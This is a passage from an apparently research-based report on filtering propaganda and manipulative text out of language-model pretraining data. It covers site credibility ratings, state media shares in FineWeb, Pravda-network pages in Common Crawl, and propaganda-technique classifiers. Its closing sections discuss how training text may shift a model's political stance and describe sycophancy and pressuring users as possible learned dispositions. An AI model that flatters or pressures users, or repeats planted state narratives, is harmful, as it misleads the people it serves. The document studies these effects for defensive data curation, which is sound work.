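Checking even three sources in every document of a large corpus would take an enormous amount of work. Rating publishers and giving every page the rating of its website takes much less. Several organisations already rate news outlets, though they measure different things.

### How three services rate outlets

Steven Brill, a journalist, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, founded the company NewsGuard in 2018. Its journalists give each news site a score from 0 to 100 based on nine criteria, which NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* explains. A site receives either all the points for a criterion or none.

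| To pass, a site must | Points |
|---|---|
| Not publish a significant amount of false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gather and present information responsibly | 18 |
| Correct its errors openly | 12.5 |
| Keep news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclose who owns and funds it | 7.5 |
| Label advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Name the people in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
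| Name its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A NewsGuard analyst drafts each rating and asks the site to comment on any criterion it is likely to fail, and editors then review the draft. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. The ratings take some account of omissions, because content that leaves out overwhelming evidence against a claim counts as badly misleading.

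The total combines accuracy with transparency, so an inaccurate site can outscore an accurate one. A site that regularly publishes serious falsehoods and fails the first two criteria but passes the rest would score 60. An accurate newsletter by anonymous writers would score 57.5 if it failed the criteria on ownership, people in charge, writers' names, corrections, and news and opinion. A filter that removed every site below 60 would therefore keep the inaccurate site and remove the newsletter. In practice, the inaccurate site would probably fail on corrections too and score 47.5. A developer interested mainly in accuracy could instead use the results for individual criteria, which NewsGuard reports alongside the total.

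Media Bias/Fact Check, whose profiles were used to choose outlets for the 2019 propaganda corpus, grades factual reporting and political bias separately, so a developer could in principle filter by accuracy alone. But lists that build on these grades can mix the two. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines sites that Media Bias/Fact Check grades poorly for factual reporting with an older list of unreliable sites. Its "mixed" category includes sites with a mixed factual record as well as sites that the older list called "political" or "bias".

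State Media Monitor rates how far governments control state and public media, based on each company's funding, ownership and editorial control. Its seven levels run from "state controlled" to "independent public". *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) groups the three most controlled levels as "controlled" and the other four as "independent". The BBC counts as independent, while Russia's RT, China's Xinhua and Qatar's Al Jazeera count as controlled. Li and colleagues stress that they are not judging how truthful any outlet is.

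### How far the ratings agree

A developer has more reason to trust credibility ratings if different raters largely agree about the same outlets. In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They found the ratings highly consistent and combined them into one list of 11,520 websites, as Yang and Menczer report in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2025).

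The six sets are not fully independent, though. According to Loth and colleagues, one of them, the Iffy index, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates poorly, so those two were bound to agree. Raters with similar professional backgrounds could also share blind spots.

Yang and Menczer tested whether language models could reproduce the combined ratings. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the addresses of 7,523 sites and asked for a credibility score for each, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model lacked information about the site. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between the models and the human experts.

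Yang and Menczer suggest that the models' ratings may agree because the models learned the same reputations from similar training data. If so, averaging ratings from several models would not remove the errors they share. For example, five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website with the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

Seven of the nine models also rated left-leaning sites more favourably than right-leaning ones, relative to the experts' scores. Instructing a model to identify as a political independent reduced this bias. All nine date from 2024 and had to answer from memory, so a newer model that could read a site's articles might do better.

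### One judgement for thousands of pages

A domain-level filter keeps or drops each page according to the rating of the website it came from. Looking up a rating takes almost no computation, and one judgement about a site can cover a huge amount of text. Li and colleagues collected about 1,200 web addresses of state media and found 118 million matching pages in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. That is roughly 100,000 pages per address, although about half of them are repeated copies from different crawls.

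Site ratings can also draw on evidence that no single page contains. Someone rating a newspaper can find out whether it usually corrects its mistakes, which an annotator cannot tell from the column about the bus lane alone.

NewsGuard has marketed its ratings to AI developers since 2023. In its launch announcement, NewsGuard (2023) offered them as signals to help models recognise trustworthy sources, and mentioned supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* now offers them for both "model training and RAG processes". In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents while answering a question. Neither the announcement nor *Detox Your AI* names a developer that has used the ratings to filter a pretraining corpus, or gives results from doing so.

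Instead of dropping low-rated sites, a developer could give their pages less weight or show the model each site's address as a tag.

### Sites that nobody has rated

NewsGuard's *Global Leader in Information Reliability* states that the company covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95 per cent of engagement with online news. For pretraining, however, the amount of text on a site matters more than the number of readers, so an obscure site with a million pages can contribute more than a popular one with a thousand.

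The developer therefore has to decide what to do with unrated sites. Loth and colleagues warn that a site's absence from their list of 2,672 domains means its credibility is unknown, not that it is reliable. The rating criteria also don't suit some sites. NewsGuard gives no score to satirical sites or to platforms that mainly publish users' posts. Loth and colleagues score satire, starting at 0.3 out of 1, below the 0.5 for "mixed" sites. A filter that removed everything under 0.4 could discard harmless jokes while keeping misleading news.

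A developer would also learn very little from a single rating for a site that hosts blogs by many unrelated writers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* traced political documents in Dolma, the pretraining corpus of the OLMo 2 models, to their websites, and the largest sources were two such hosts, BlogSpot and WordPress.

The same audit found that left- and right-leaning documents tend to come from different kinds of site. Among the 25 largest sources, blogs supplied 17 per cent of the right-leaning documents and 12 per cent of the left-leaning ones. Established news outlets supplied 7 per cent of the right-leaning documents and 11 per cent of the left-leaning ones.

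A filter that kept only established news outlets would therefore change the political balance of the corpus. The sample contained 12,790 left-leaning and 4,644 right-leaning documents, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. Based on the percentages above, about 1,400 left-leaning and 325 right-leaning documents would remain, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. These figures are rough because the program that sorted the documents made many mistakes. A filter that removed only low-rated sites would avoid this effect, but it would leave the blogs unchecked.

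In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues propose a way to extend existing ratings to unrated news sites. They imagine a reader who follows links at random, gains a point for reaching a site known to be reliable and loses a point for reaching one known to be unreliable. In the simplest version, a site's score is the total the reader can expect after leaving it, with later steps counting for less. If 30 per cent of a site's links lead to reliable sites, 10 per cent to unreliable ones and the rest to unrated ones, the first step adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to its score.

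A dishonest site could raise this score by linking to the BBC. Another version uses incoming links, which are harder to fake because the site cannot easily get the BBC to link back. Burdisso and colleagues applied their methods to about 17,000 English-language news sites and report a correlation of 0.80 with scores from journalists. Yang and Menczer found a lower correlation of 0.50 for language models, though the two studies used different sites and reference scores.

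### Good articles in poor outlets

Even an accurate rating describes only the site as a whole. Microsoft, which has offered NewsGuard ratings to its users, tells them that the ratings do not apply to individual articles. It gives the example of the *Seattle Times*, which scores 100 per cent but often publishes opinion pieces. A domain-level filter would keep the column about the bus lane if it appeared in a newspaper with that score.

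A filter that excludes low-rated outlets will also remove sound reporting. Suppose a low-rated outlet has 10,000 articles, 20 per cent of them misleading, and a high-rated one has 100,000, 3 per cent of them misleading. The filter would remove 2,000 misleading articles along with 8,000 sound ones, and would keep the high-rated outlet's 3,000 misleading articles.

| | Misleading articles | Other articles |
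|---|---|---|
| Low-rated outlet, removed | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| High-rated outlet, kept | 3,000 | 97,000 |

The filter lowers the misleading share of the corpus from 4.5 to 3 per cent. It discards four sound articles for every misleading one it removes, and it leaves most of the misleading ones. Many real outlets are probably as mixed as the first one here, since "mixed" sites make up half of the list by Loth and colleagues.

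### State media in FineWeb

Li and colleagues used site labels to measure how much state media FineWeb contains. They prompted a language model to find the web addresses of outlets in State Media Monitor, checked each address by hand, and extracted all matching pages.

In the English crawls, the share of state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole became a smaller part of the corpus. Multiplying the two sets of percentages gives a clearer picture:

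| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets had only a slightly larger share of English pages in 2025 than in 2013, while pages from independent public media almost disappeared. Li and colleagues find abrupt changes in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled, and from late 2024, when the number of independent pages fell several-fold. They attribute this drop to publishers blocking web crawlers.

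Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to specify which parts of a site crawlers may visit, although crawlers can ignore it. If reputable publishers block crawlers and propaganda sites allow them, propaganda will make up a larger share of the corpus even if nobody publishes more of it. A domain-level filter can't restore the missing journalism, even if it removes the propaganda.

State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. The figures below pool crawls from mid-2013 to mid-2024, and the last column is the product of the other two.

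| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |

A developer that removed state-controlled outlets would lose about a tenth of the available Uyghur pages, in a language that already has little text. Removing all state media would also exclude the public broadcasters that supply much of the Scottish Gaelic text.

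State control is also a poor guide to which claims are true. Li and colleagues compared how state-controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets described the events of 2014. A Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia annexed it. A filter based on state control would remove both statements.

The labels can also change while the text stays the same. In 2025 State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled. This changed the label of about 9.2 million of the 15.7 million English pages from US state media (58.3 per cent). Under the earlier classification, none of the pages came from controlled outlets.

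Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America report from 2015 counts as controlled even though State Media Monitor still classed the agency as independent in 2024. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share of English state media still rises from 33 to 82 per cent. A developer filtering old pages would do better to use the rating from when each page appeared, if one exists.

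### Propaganda networks in Common Crawl

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for known propaganda operations in Common Crawl, the web archive from which FineWeb is built. One was the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that have published millions of items with the help of AI tools. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site provides a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy for crawlers to collect.

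Each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion items, so even 40,000 articles are a tiny fraction of the archive. They could still matter on subjects that few other sites cover. DFRLab also points out that developers filter and deduplicate the archive before training, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model.

To test whether propaganda had reached a large language model's training data, DFRLab gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles and checked whether it continued them word for word.

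| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Not testable, because most of it appeared after the model's training data ends in December 2023 |
| An RT article from January 2023 about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
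| News pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Many pages, but no article text in those DFRLab checked | Not reproduced |

The Glassbridge pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive stored empty pages.

The RT result is good evidence that Meta trained the model on that article, though the text may have come from copies on other sites. It does not show that the model treats the article's claims as true. The model's failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News does not show that Meta excluded it, because models can learn from text without memorising it. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future models' answers. There is some support for the claim that training data has been compromised, but no test of a model trained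 on Pravda material supports the prediction about future models.

A domain-level filter works well against the Pravda network, because researchers track its addresses and its sites exist to spread propaganda. It works less well when other sites republish propaganda. Glassbridge's domains also carry paid press releases, which do not depend on JavaScript. In one case, the Llama model almost exactly reproduced a release from China's state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. Blocking CGTN's website would not have removed copies of the release on other sites.

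Such copying may be common. Waight and colleagues (2026) searched training corpora for Chinese state-coordinated media and found that only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer could catch some of the rest by comparing text from blocked sites with the whole corpus. That takes far more computation than looking up an address and could also remove articles that quote propaganda to criticise it.

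### The dispute over NewsGuard's neutrality

A domain-level filter also depends on who does the rating, and NewsGuard's critics accuse it of favouring the left. The company gives a score of 20 to the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump. In WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), a Newsmax spokesman calls Brill a Democratic Party activist and donor who founded NewsGuard to deprive conservative media of advertising. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that, for example, there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections.

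Individual scores give the critics only limited support. Truthdig's *Trump’s FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* lists several from a *Wall Street Journal* editorial. Fox News, on the right, scored 69.5 and MS NOW, on the left, 49.5, while the conservative *National Review* scored 92.5 and CNN 80. These are too few outlets to settle the question either way. Truthdig also notes that Crovitz used to be the *Journal*'s publisher, which may have influenced the newspaper's defence of NewsGuard.

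Yang and Menczer found that left-leaning sites tend to have higher expert ratings in the combined list. This could mean that the raters favour the left, or that the left-leaning sites on the list are more reliable on average. Yang and Menczer also cite an experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which people's ratings of news sources varied with their politics, but the two sides' combined ratings correlated strongly with experts' ratings. This suggests that the experts' ratings don't simply reflect one side's opinion, although it doesn't show that NewsGuard scored any particular outlet fairly.

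The dispute became a legal one in May 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records. Officially, the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to boycott certain outlets, not whether the ratings were fair. FTC chairman Ferguson describes the demand in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* as a routine part of an investigation in which the FTC had also sent demands to many other organisations. NewsGuard argued that the demand was retaliation for journalism the government disliked, citing Ferguson's own statements, including a 2024 post accusing the company of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media.

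The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard sued in February 2026, challenging both the FTC's demand for its records and a condition the FTC had attached to a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic. NewsGuard said the condition effectively prohibited Omnicom from using its services. In April the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. They agreed not to direct advertisers' money according to judgements about an outlet's truthfulness or journalistic standards unless the advertisers explicitly asked them to.

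The FTC then withdrew its demand, saying the settlement had made the records unnecessary. NewsGuard said the settlement harmed it further by cutting it off from more customers. A judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and on 6 October 2026 the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about that harm, as Perlman reports in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (2026).

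These restrictions apply to advertising companies, not to AI developers. But a developer who filters by one company's scores still adopts that company's judgements about disputed outlets. To find out how much those judgements affect the results, the developer could run the filter with two or three sets of ratings and compare which pages each removes, particularly from left-wing and right-wing outlets.

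## Language models as annotators of whole corpora

A website's rating applies equally to a misleading column and the sports reports published beside it. A developer who wants to tell them apart needs a program that reads each document. Large language models can do this, but running one on billions of documents is expensive.

### From a sample to a corpus

Developers usually avoid most of that expense by using the procedure that produced FineWeb-Edu. A large model labels a sample of documents, and a small classifier trained on those labels scores the whole corpus. Before training the classifier, people can check some of the labels and revise the large model's instructions if they find mistakes.

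Those instructions can strongly affect the scores. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) used Llama 3.3 to rate documents for educational value, diversity and clarity, and instructed it to give a lower score when in doubt. A similar rule in a prompt about manipulation would lower the scores of many borderline documents before anyone chose a threshold.

Labelling a corpus with a classifier instead of a large language model saves a lot of money. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that selects text suitable for primary-school pupils, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Some classifiers need less computing power than FineWeb-Edu's, which took 6,000 GPU hours. *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports that fastText, a simpler program that relies on words and short phrases, can process the same 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000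 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors. FastText could learn that "reckless" is a loaded word, but it would probably struggle to judge whether an argument is fair.

*TBDFiltering* (2026) instead saves money by grouping similar documents, having a large model judge a few from each group, and applying the verdict to the rest. This works if most groups are almost entirely good or almost entirely bad. But the honest and misleading columns about the bus lane share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they could easily end up in the same group.

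### How well large models label techniques

The first studies with GPT-4 gave mixed results. In 2023, Sprenkamp and colleagues had it name the techniques used in whole articles, and *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that it came close to the best specialised programs of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at marking the exact words where a technique appears. In a 2024 study by Hasanain and colleagues, which *ProBel* cites, it scored an F1 of only 0.117 on Arabic text and 0.111 on English.

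Newer models do better, but small models trained on human labels still outperform them. The table compares the best of the trained models in *ProBel*, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, with two large models that received only instructions.

| Task, on English text | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the text contains any technique | 0.663 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
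| Name the groups, out of six | 0.374 | 0.369 | 0.449 |
| Name the techniques, out of 23 | 0.276 | 0.284 | 0.392 |
| Mark the exact words and name the technique | 0.196 | 0.218 | 0.255 |

Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step slightly lowered all four of its English scores but raised the Arabic ones. Annotators follow conventions about where a span ends and how strong a word must be to count as loaded, and a model probably learns these more easily from examples than from definitions.

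Trained models can also learn patterns specific to one collection. When the researchers enlarged the English training set, a model trained only on the yes-or-no labels improved from 0.582 to 0.711 on the new test articles but fell from 0.641 to 0.593 on an older English test set. A model trained on all the tasks, but only in English, scored 0.047 for naming techniques in Arabic, down from 0.238 before training. A developer with a multilingual corpus would therefore need labelled examples in each language, or at least a test in each.

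*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* tries to improve a model without changing its parameters. The model writes out its reasoning about an article, then marks the propaganda spans. It tries again after reading its reasoning about two other articles, and the new attempt replaces the old one only if its spans overlap more with the human labels. After 25 rounds, the researchers put a few of the refined examples into the prompt for new articles.

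On the 1,266 Indian articles, this raised the average F1 across techniques from 0.263 to 0.364, while training the model directly on the labels gave 0.412. With the same settings on the 2020 propaganda corpus, the method scored 0.155, below the model's 0.187 without examples. These scores use a different measure of overlap from *ProBel*'s, so they are comparable only within the study.

| Technique | F1, Indian articles | F1, 2020 corpus |
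|---|---|---|
| Flag-waving | 0.553 | 0.223 |
| Slogans | 0.495 | 0.125 |
| Appeal to fear (and other emotions, in the Indian articles) | 0.382 | 0.173 |
| Name calling | 0.368 | 0.280 |
| Doubt | 0.290 | 0.189 |
| Loaded language | 0.255 | 0.180 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.168 | 0.087 |

The researchers attribute the gap to subject matter. The Indian articles all concern two events, so the examples in the prompt nearly always match the new article's subject. The 2020 corpus covers many unrelated events. Subject matter cannot be the whole explanation, because examples from the Indian articles worked better on the 2020 corpus than its own examples did, with scores from 0.185 to 0.224.

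In other tests, performance also varies greatly by technique, though the same techniques are not always easy. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), most models did fairly well on loaded language and name calling but poorly on clichés, bandwagon and black-and-white fallacies. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.68 for loaded language, depending on which language the text is in, but between 0 and 0.26 for questioning someone's reputation.

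### People who check a model's suggestions

Showing people a model's labels can make their own labels much more consistent. Sahitaj and colleagues asked three annotators to choose the main technique in each of 355 tweets that earlier annotators had classed as Russian propaganda. In a second round, with different tweets, the annotators also saw the spans and technique labels that Llama 3.3 suggested.

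| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for three broad groups | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Alpha for 14 techniques | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Average time per tweet | 152 seconds | 41 seconds |

The higher agreement does not show that the labels became more accurate, because three people who follow the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports this kind of anchoring among crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task.

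The researchers tried to limit the problem by hiding the model's overall label for each tweet. But in tweets with at least three marked spans, the label on the first span matched the hidden one 77 per cent of the time, so annotators could often guess it. The second round also differed from the first in that it used a sample balanced across techniques, one annotator was new, and the other two had practised. A stronger test would give some annotators deliberately wrong suggestions and count how often they accepted them.

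### Training a small model on the labels

Sahitaj and colleagues trained four small models to reproduce the labels of a larger one, Llama, a method called distillation. The best, with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.67 for finding roughly the same spans as Llama and 0.40 when the technique also had to match. Both scores measure how closely it copied Llama's labels, including any political bias in them.

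Errors can build up from one model to the next. Suppose a large model gives the same yes-or-no label as a careful reader for 80 per cent of documents, and a small model agrees with the large one for 80 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the small model agrees with the reader on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of documents. The second term covers documents where the two errors cancel out.

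Classifiers learn some properties from a language model's labels better than others. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a classifier for medical documents trained on Claude Sonnet 4's labels reached an F1 of 0.94, while the general quality classifier in *Gaperon* reached 0.75. Manipulation is probably closer to quality than to medicine, since people dispute what counts as manipulation. *Shaping capabilities* also found that adding random errors to the labels made filtering substantially worse, and that document-level classifiers, unlike token-level ones, did not recover well from poor labels.

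Where human labels exist, training a model directly on them seems to work better than training it on reasoning written by a language model. *ProBel* gave GPT-5 the correct labels, had it write reasoning that led to them, and trained a small model on the result. That model scored 0.668 on the English yes-or-no task, compared with 0.735 for a similar model trained directly on the human labels.

### Whole articles and counts of techniques

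A developer can ask a model for a single judgement about each document or count the techniques the document contains. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) compare the two approaches directly in *When Agents Persuade*. They had three language models write propaganda and neutral news articles, then trained one detector to judge whole articles and another to identify six common techniques.

Three annotators checked 200 articles written by one of the models, Llama 3.1. One annotator read all 200 and the other two read 100 each. The first annotator's agreement with the other two on whether an article was propaganda had kappas of 0.85 and 0.81, and alpha for all three was 0.83. The researchers also compared the annotators' counts of each technique in an article, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for similar counts.

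| Technique | Agreement between annotators | Agreement between detector and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Loaded language | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Name calling | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

Jose and colleagues dropped the "doubt" technique from their analysis because of these results. The other rows somewhat overstate agreement, since two annotators can reach the same count by marking different phrases. The detectors were also less accurate on finer-grained tasks, with an F1 of 0.98 for whole articles, 0.82 for techniques in single sentences, and 0.30 in an early attempt to mark exact phrases.

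This suggests scoring a document by asking a direct question about the whole text rather than by adding up technique counts, which would combine several less reliable judgements. Technique labels could still help a person see why a document scored badly.

However, these articles were unusually easy to classify. Llama was prompted to write either extreme, one-sided and urgent propaganda or balanced, neutral news, so few articles fell in between. When the same annotators had earlier labelled 500 real news articles, their kappas were only 0.62 and 0.60 at first, rising to 0.87 and 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements and relabelled the articles. The article detector was then trained partly on those labels, excluding the articles on which the annotators still disagreed. It therefore agreed closely with the annotators on the Llama articles partly because it had learned their particular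 standard.

### False alarms when manipulation is rare

The earlier example of a million web pages, 1 per cent of them manipulative, showed how rarity lowers precision. In general, let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless documents that the detector flags. Then

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose instead that 2 per cent of the million documents are manipulative, and the classifier again has a recall of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It catches 16,000 of the 20,000 manipulative documents and wrongly flags 49,000 of the 980,000 others, so its precision is about 25 per cent, up from 14 per cent. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.6 per cent for half of its flags to be right at the same recall.

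Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more manipulative documents. The recall and false-alarm rates in this table are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Manipulative share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 15% | 19,000 | 147,000 | 11% | 0.1% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% | 0.4% |
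| High | 60% | 1% | 12,000 | 9,800 | 55% | 0.8% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 1,960 | 80% | 1.2% |

The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A developer with plenty of text might accept the second row, which loses 5 per cent of the harmless documents. That would be less acceptable if most of the lost documents were of one kind, such as opinion columns. *LittleLearner* chose a strict threshold, and its filter kept almost no text that was too advanced for young pupils but only 35 to 42 per cent of the suitable documents.

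The estimated precision of the detector in *When Agents Persuade* is sensitive to small disagreements between annotators. The detector wrongly flagged 13 of 128 non-propaganda articles (10.2 per cent) by the first annotator's labels, and 3 of 116 (2.6 per cent) by the other two annotators' labels. In a corpus where 2 per cent of documents are propaganda, those rates would give a precision of 17 and 44 per cent respectively. The annotators' high kappa, measured on a sample where about four in ten articles were propaganda, does not show this difference.

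A second check on the flagged documents would help. In the example with 65,000 flags, a second labeller with the same error rates would keep 12,800 correct flags and only 2,450 wrong ones, for a precision of 84 per cent. But that assumes the two labellers make unrelated mistakes. If the small classifier learned from the large model that does the second check, both will probably be wrong about many of the same documents.

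Developers also need to test on realistic samples. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an Arabic project, two quality classifiers had high accuracy on one set of pages but an F1 of 0, because they identified none of the good pages. The researchers then compared their classifiers on 52 examples, half good and half bad, which is too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that made no mistakes on 26 harmless documents could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 11 per cent.

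Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a few hundred flagged documents, but recall takes much more work. At the medium threshold above, the 935,000 unflagged documents include the 4,000 that were missed, so a reader would have to read about 2,300 unflagged documents to find ten missed ones.

### Quotations, topics and explanations

Some harmless documents, such as those that quote or criticise propaganda, are much more likely than others to trigger false alarms, but the arithmetic treats these errors as random. The technique detector in *When Agents Persuade* flagged name calling in a report that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless". *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examines the same problem in detectors of hate speech and misinformation, which can flag people who repeat a false or hateful claim to answer it.

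The training labels are partly at fault, because a program trained on the 2019 propaganda corpus will mark quoted slogans the way the corpus's annotators did. A developer who wants to keep fact-checks and histories of propaganda would need a separate label for whether the writer endorses the quoted words.

Models also react to the subject of a text rather than to a persuasion technique. Jose and colleagues' detector labelled "praying for our state", written after an earthquake, as flag-waving, and a factual report that people were wondering when the next one would come as an appeal to fear. It also marked loaded language in a sentence about sugar prices "languishing" at a low level. In the Indian articles, a model marked the words "unlawful" and "not legally correct", where the annotators had found no technique. Documents about war, disasters and crime would therefore get more false flags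 than documents about gardening.

One way to test whether a program is responding to a persuasion technique or to the subject is to write pairs of texts on the same subject, with and without the technique. If the program flags both a column about a bus lane that uses the technique and a plain report of the same facts, it is probably responding to the subject.

A model can give a fluent explanation that fits a label but isn't the reason for it, so the explanation is weak evidence that the flag is justified. For *ProBel*, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the correct label, techniques and spans and asked it to explain them. A model trained on such explanations learns to write a plausible justification for whatever label it gives. If it wrongly marked "useless" in the football report, it could still explain correctly that the word is insulting.

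The method tested on the Indian articles puts the reasoning before the label, so the reasoning can at least influence the label. In a small sample, experts judged that 83 per cent of the reasoning kept to the right technique after refinement, compared with none before. But the method's spans matched the annotators' only moderately, with an average F1 of 0.364. Someone who approved labels because the reasoning sounded right would therefore approve many that the annotators had not given.

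## Whether manipulative text in pretraining shapes how a model behaves

Labelling a corpus for manipulation is worth the expense only if training on manipulative documents does some harm. A model that trains on the column about the bus lane could learn the columnist's opinion, the columnist's way of writing, or a general tendency to manipulate people. An experiment that demonstrates one of these may be no evidence of the others.

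### Stance, style and disposition

A model adopts a text's stance when it repeats the text's claims or takes the writer's side. After training on thousands of columns against bus lanes, a model might tell users that bus lanes ruin shops, and it could do so in a calm and helpful tone.

A model trained on campaign leaflets can write in their style when asked. That ability isn't a fault in itself, because novelists, teachers and people who study propaganda have good reasons to ask for examples.

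A model's disposition shows up across many subjects without anyone asking for it. Sycophancy is one example, and a habit of frightening users into agreement would be another.

| Effect | A request that tests for it | Evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | "Do bus lanes harm shops?" | The model says that they do, whatever the evidence |
| Style | "Write an angry column against a bus lane." | The model uses loaded language and appeals to fear skilfully |
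| Disposition | "Should I pay more into my pension?" | The model flatters or pressures the user, though nobody asked it to |

The third premise in the argument for filtering is that manipulative text makes models more inclined to be manipulative, dishonest or sycophantic. There is some reason to doubt this, because a model that learns to predict text can continue a manipulative leaflet in the same style without writing recipes that way. The premise is true only if habits from human columnists' writing carry over to an assistant's answers.

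### State-scripted news and a model's stance

There is good evidence that training text can change a model's stance. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, first measured how much Chinese state-coordinated news a training corpus contains. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved news. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, and counted two documents as a match if they shared many five-word sequences.

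About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites. Most of the matching documents share only some passages with the state articles, so the 1.64 per cent figure may overstate how much of the corpus is state-written. But the two collections cover only some of the news that the Chinese state influences.

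To find out what such text does to a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 Chinese documents from a different corpus:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that followed government scripts.
- **Non-scripted news:** other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
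- **General web text:** CulturaX documents of similar length, without the state-coordinated ones.

They then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. They asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model trained on the same instructions but no extra Chinese text, and judged which was more favourable to the Chinese government.

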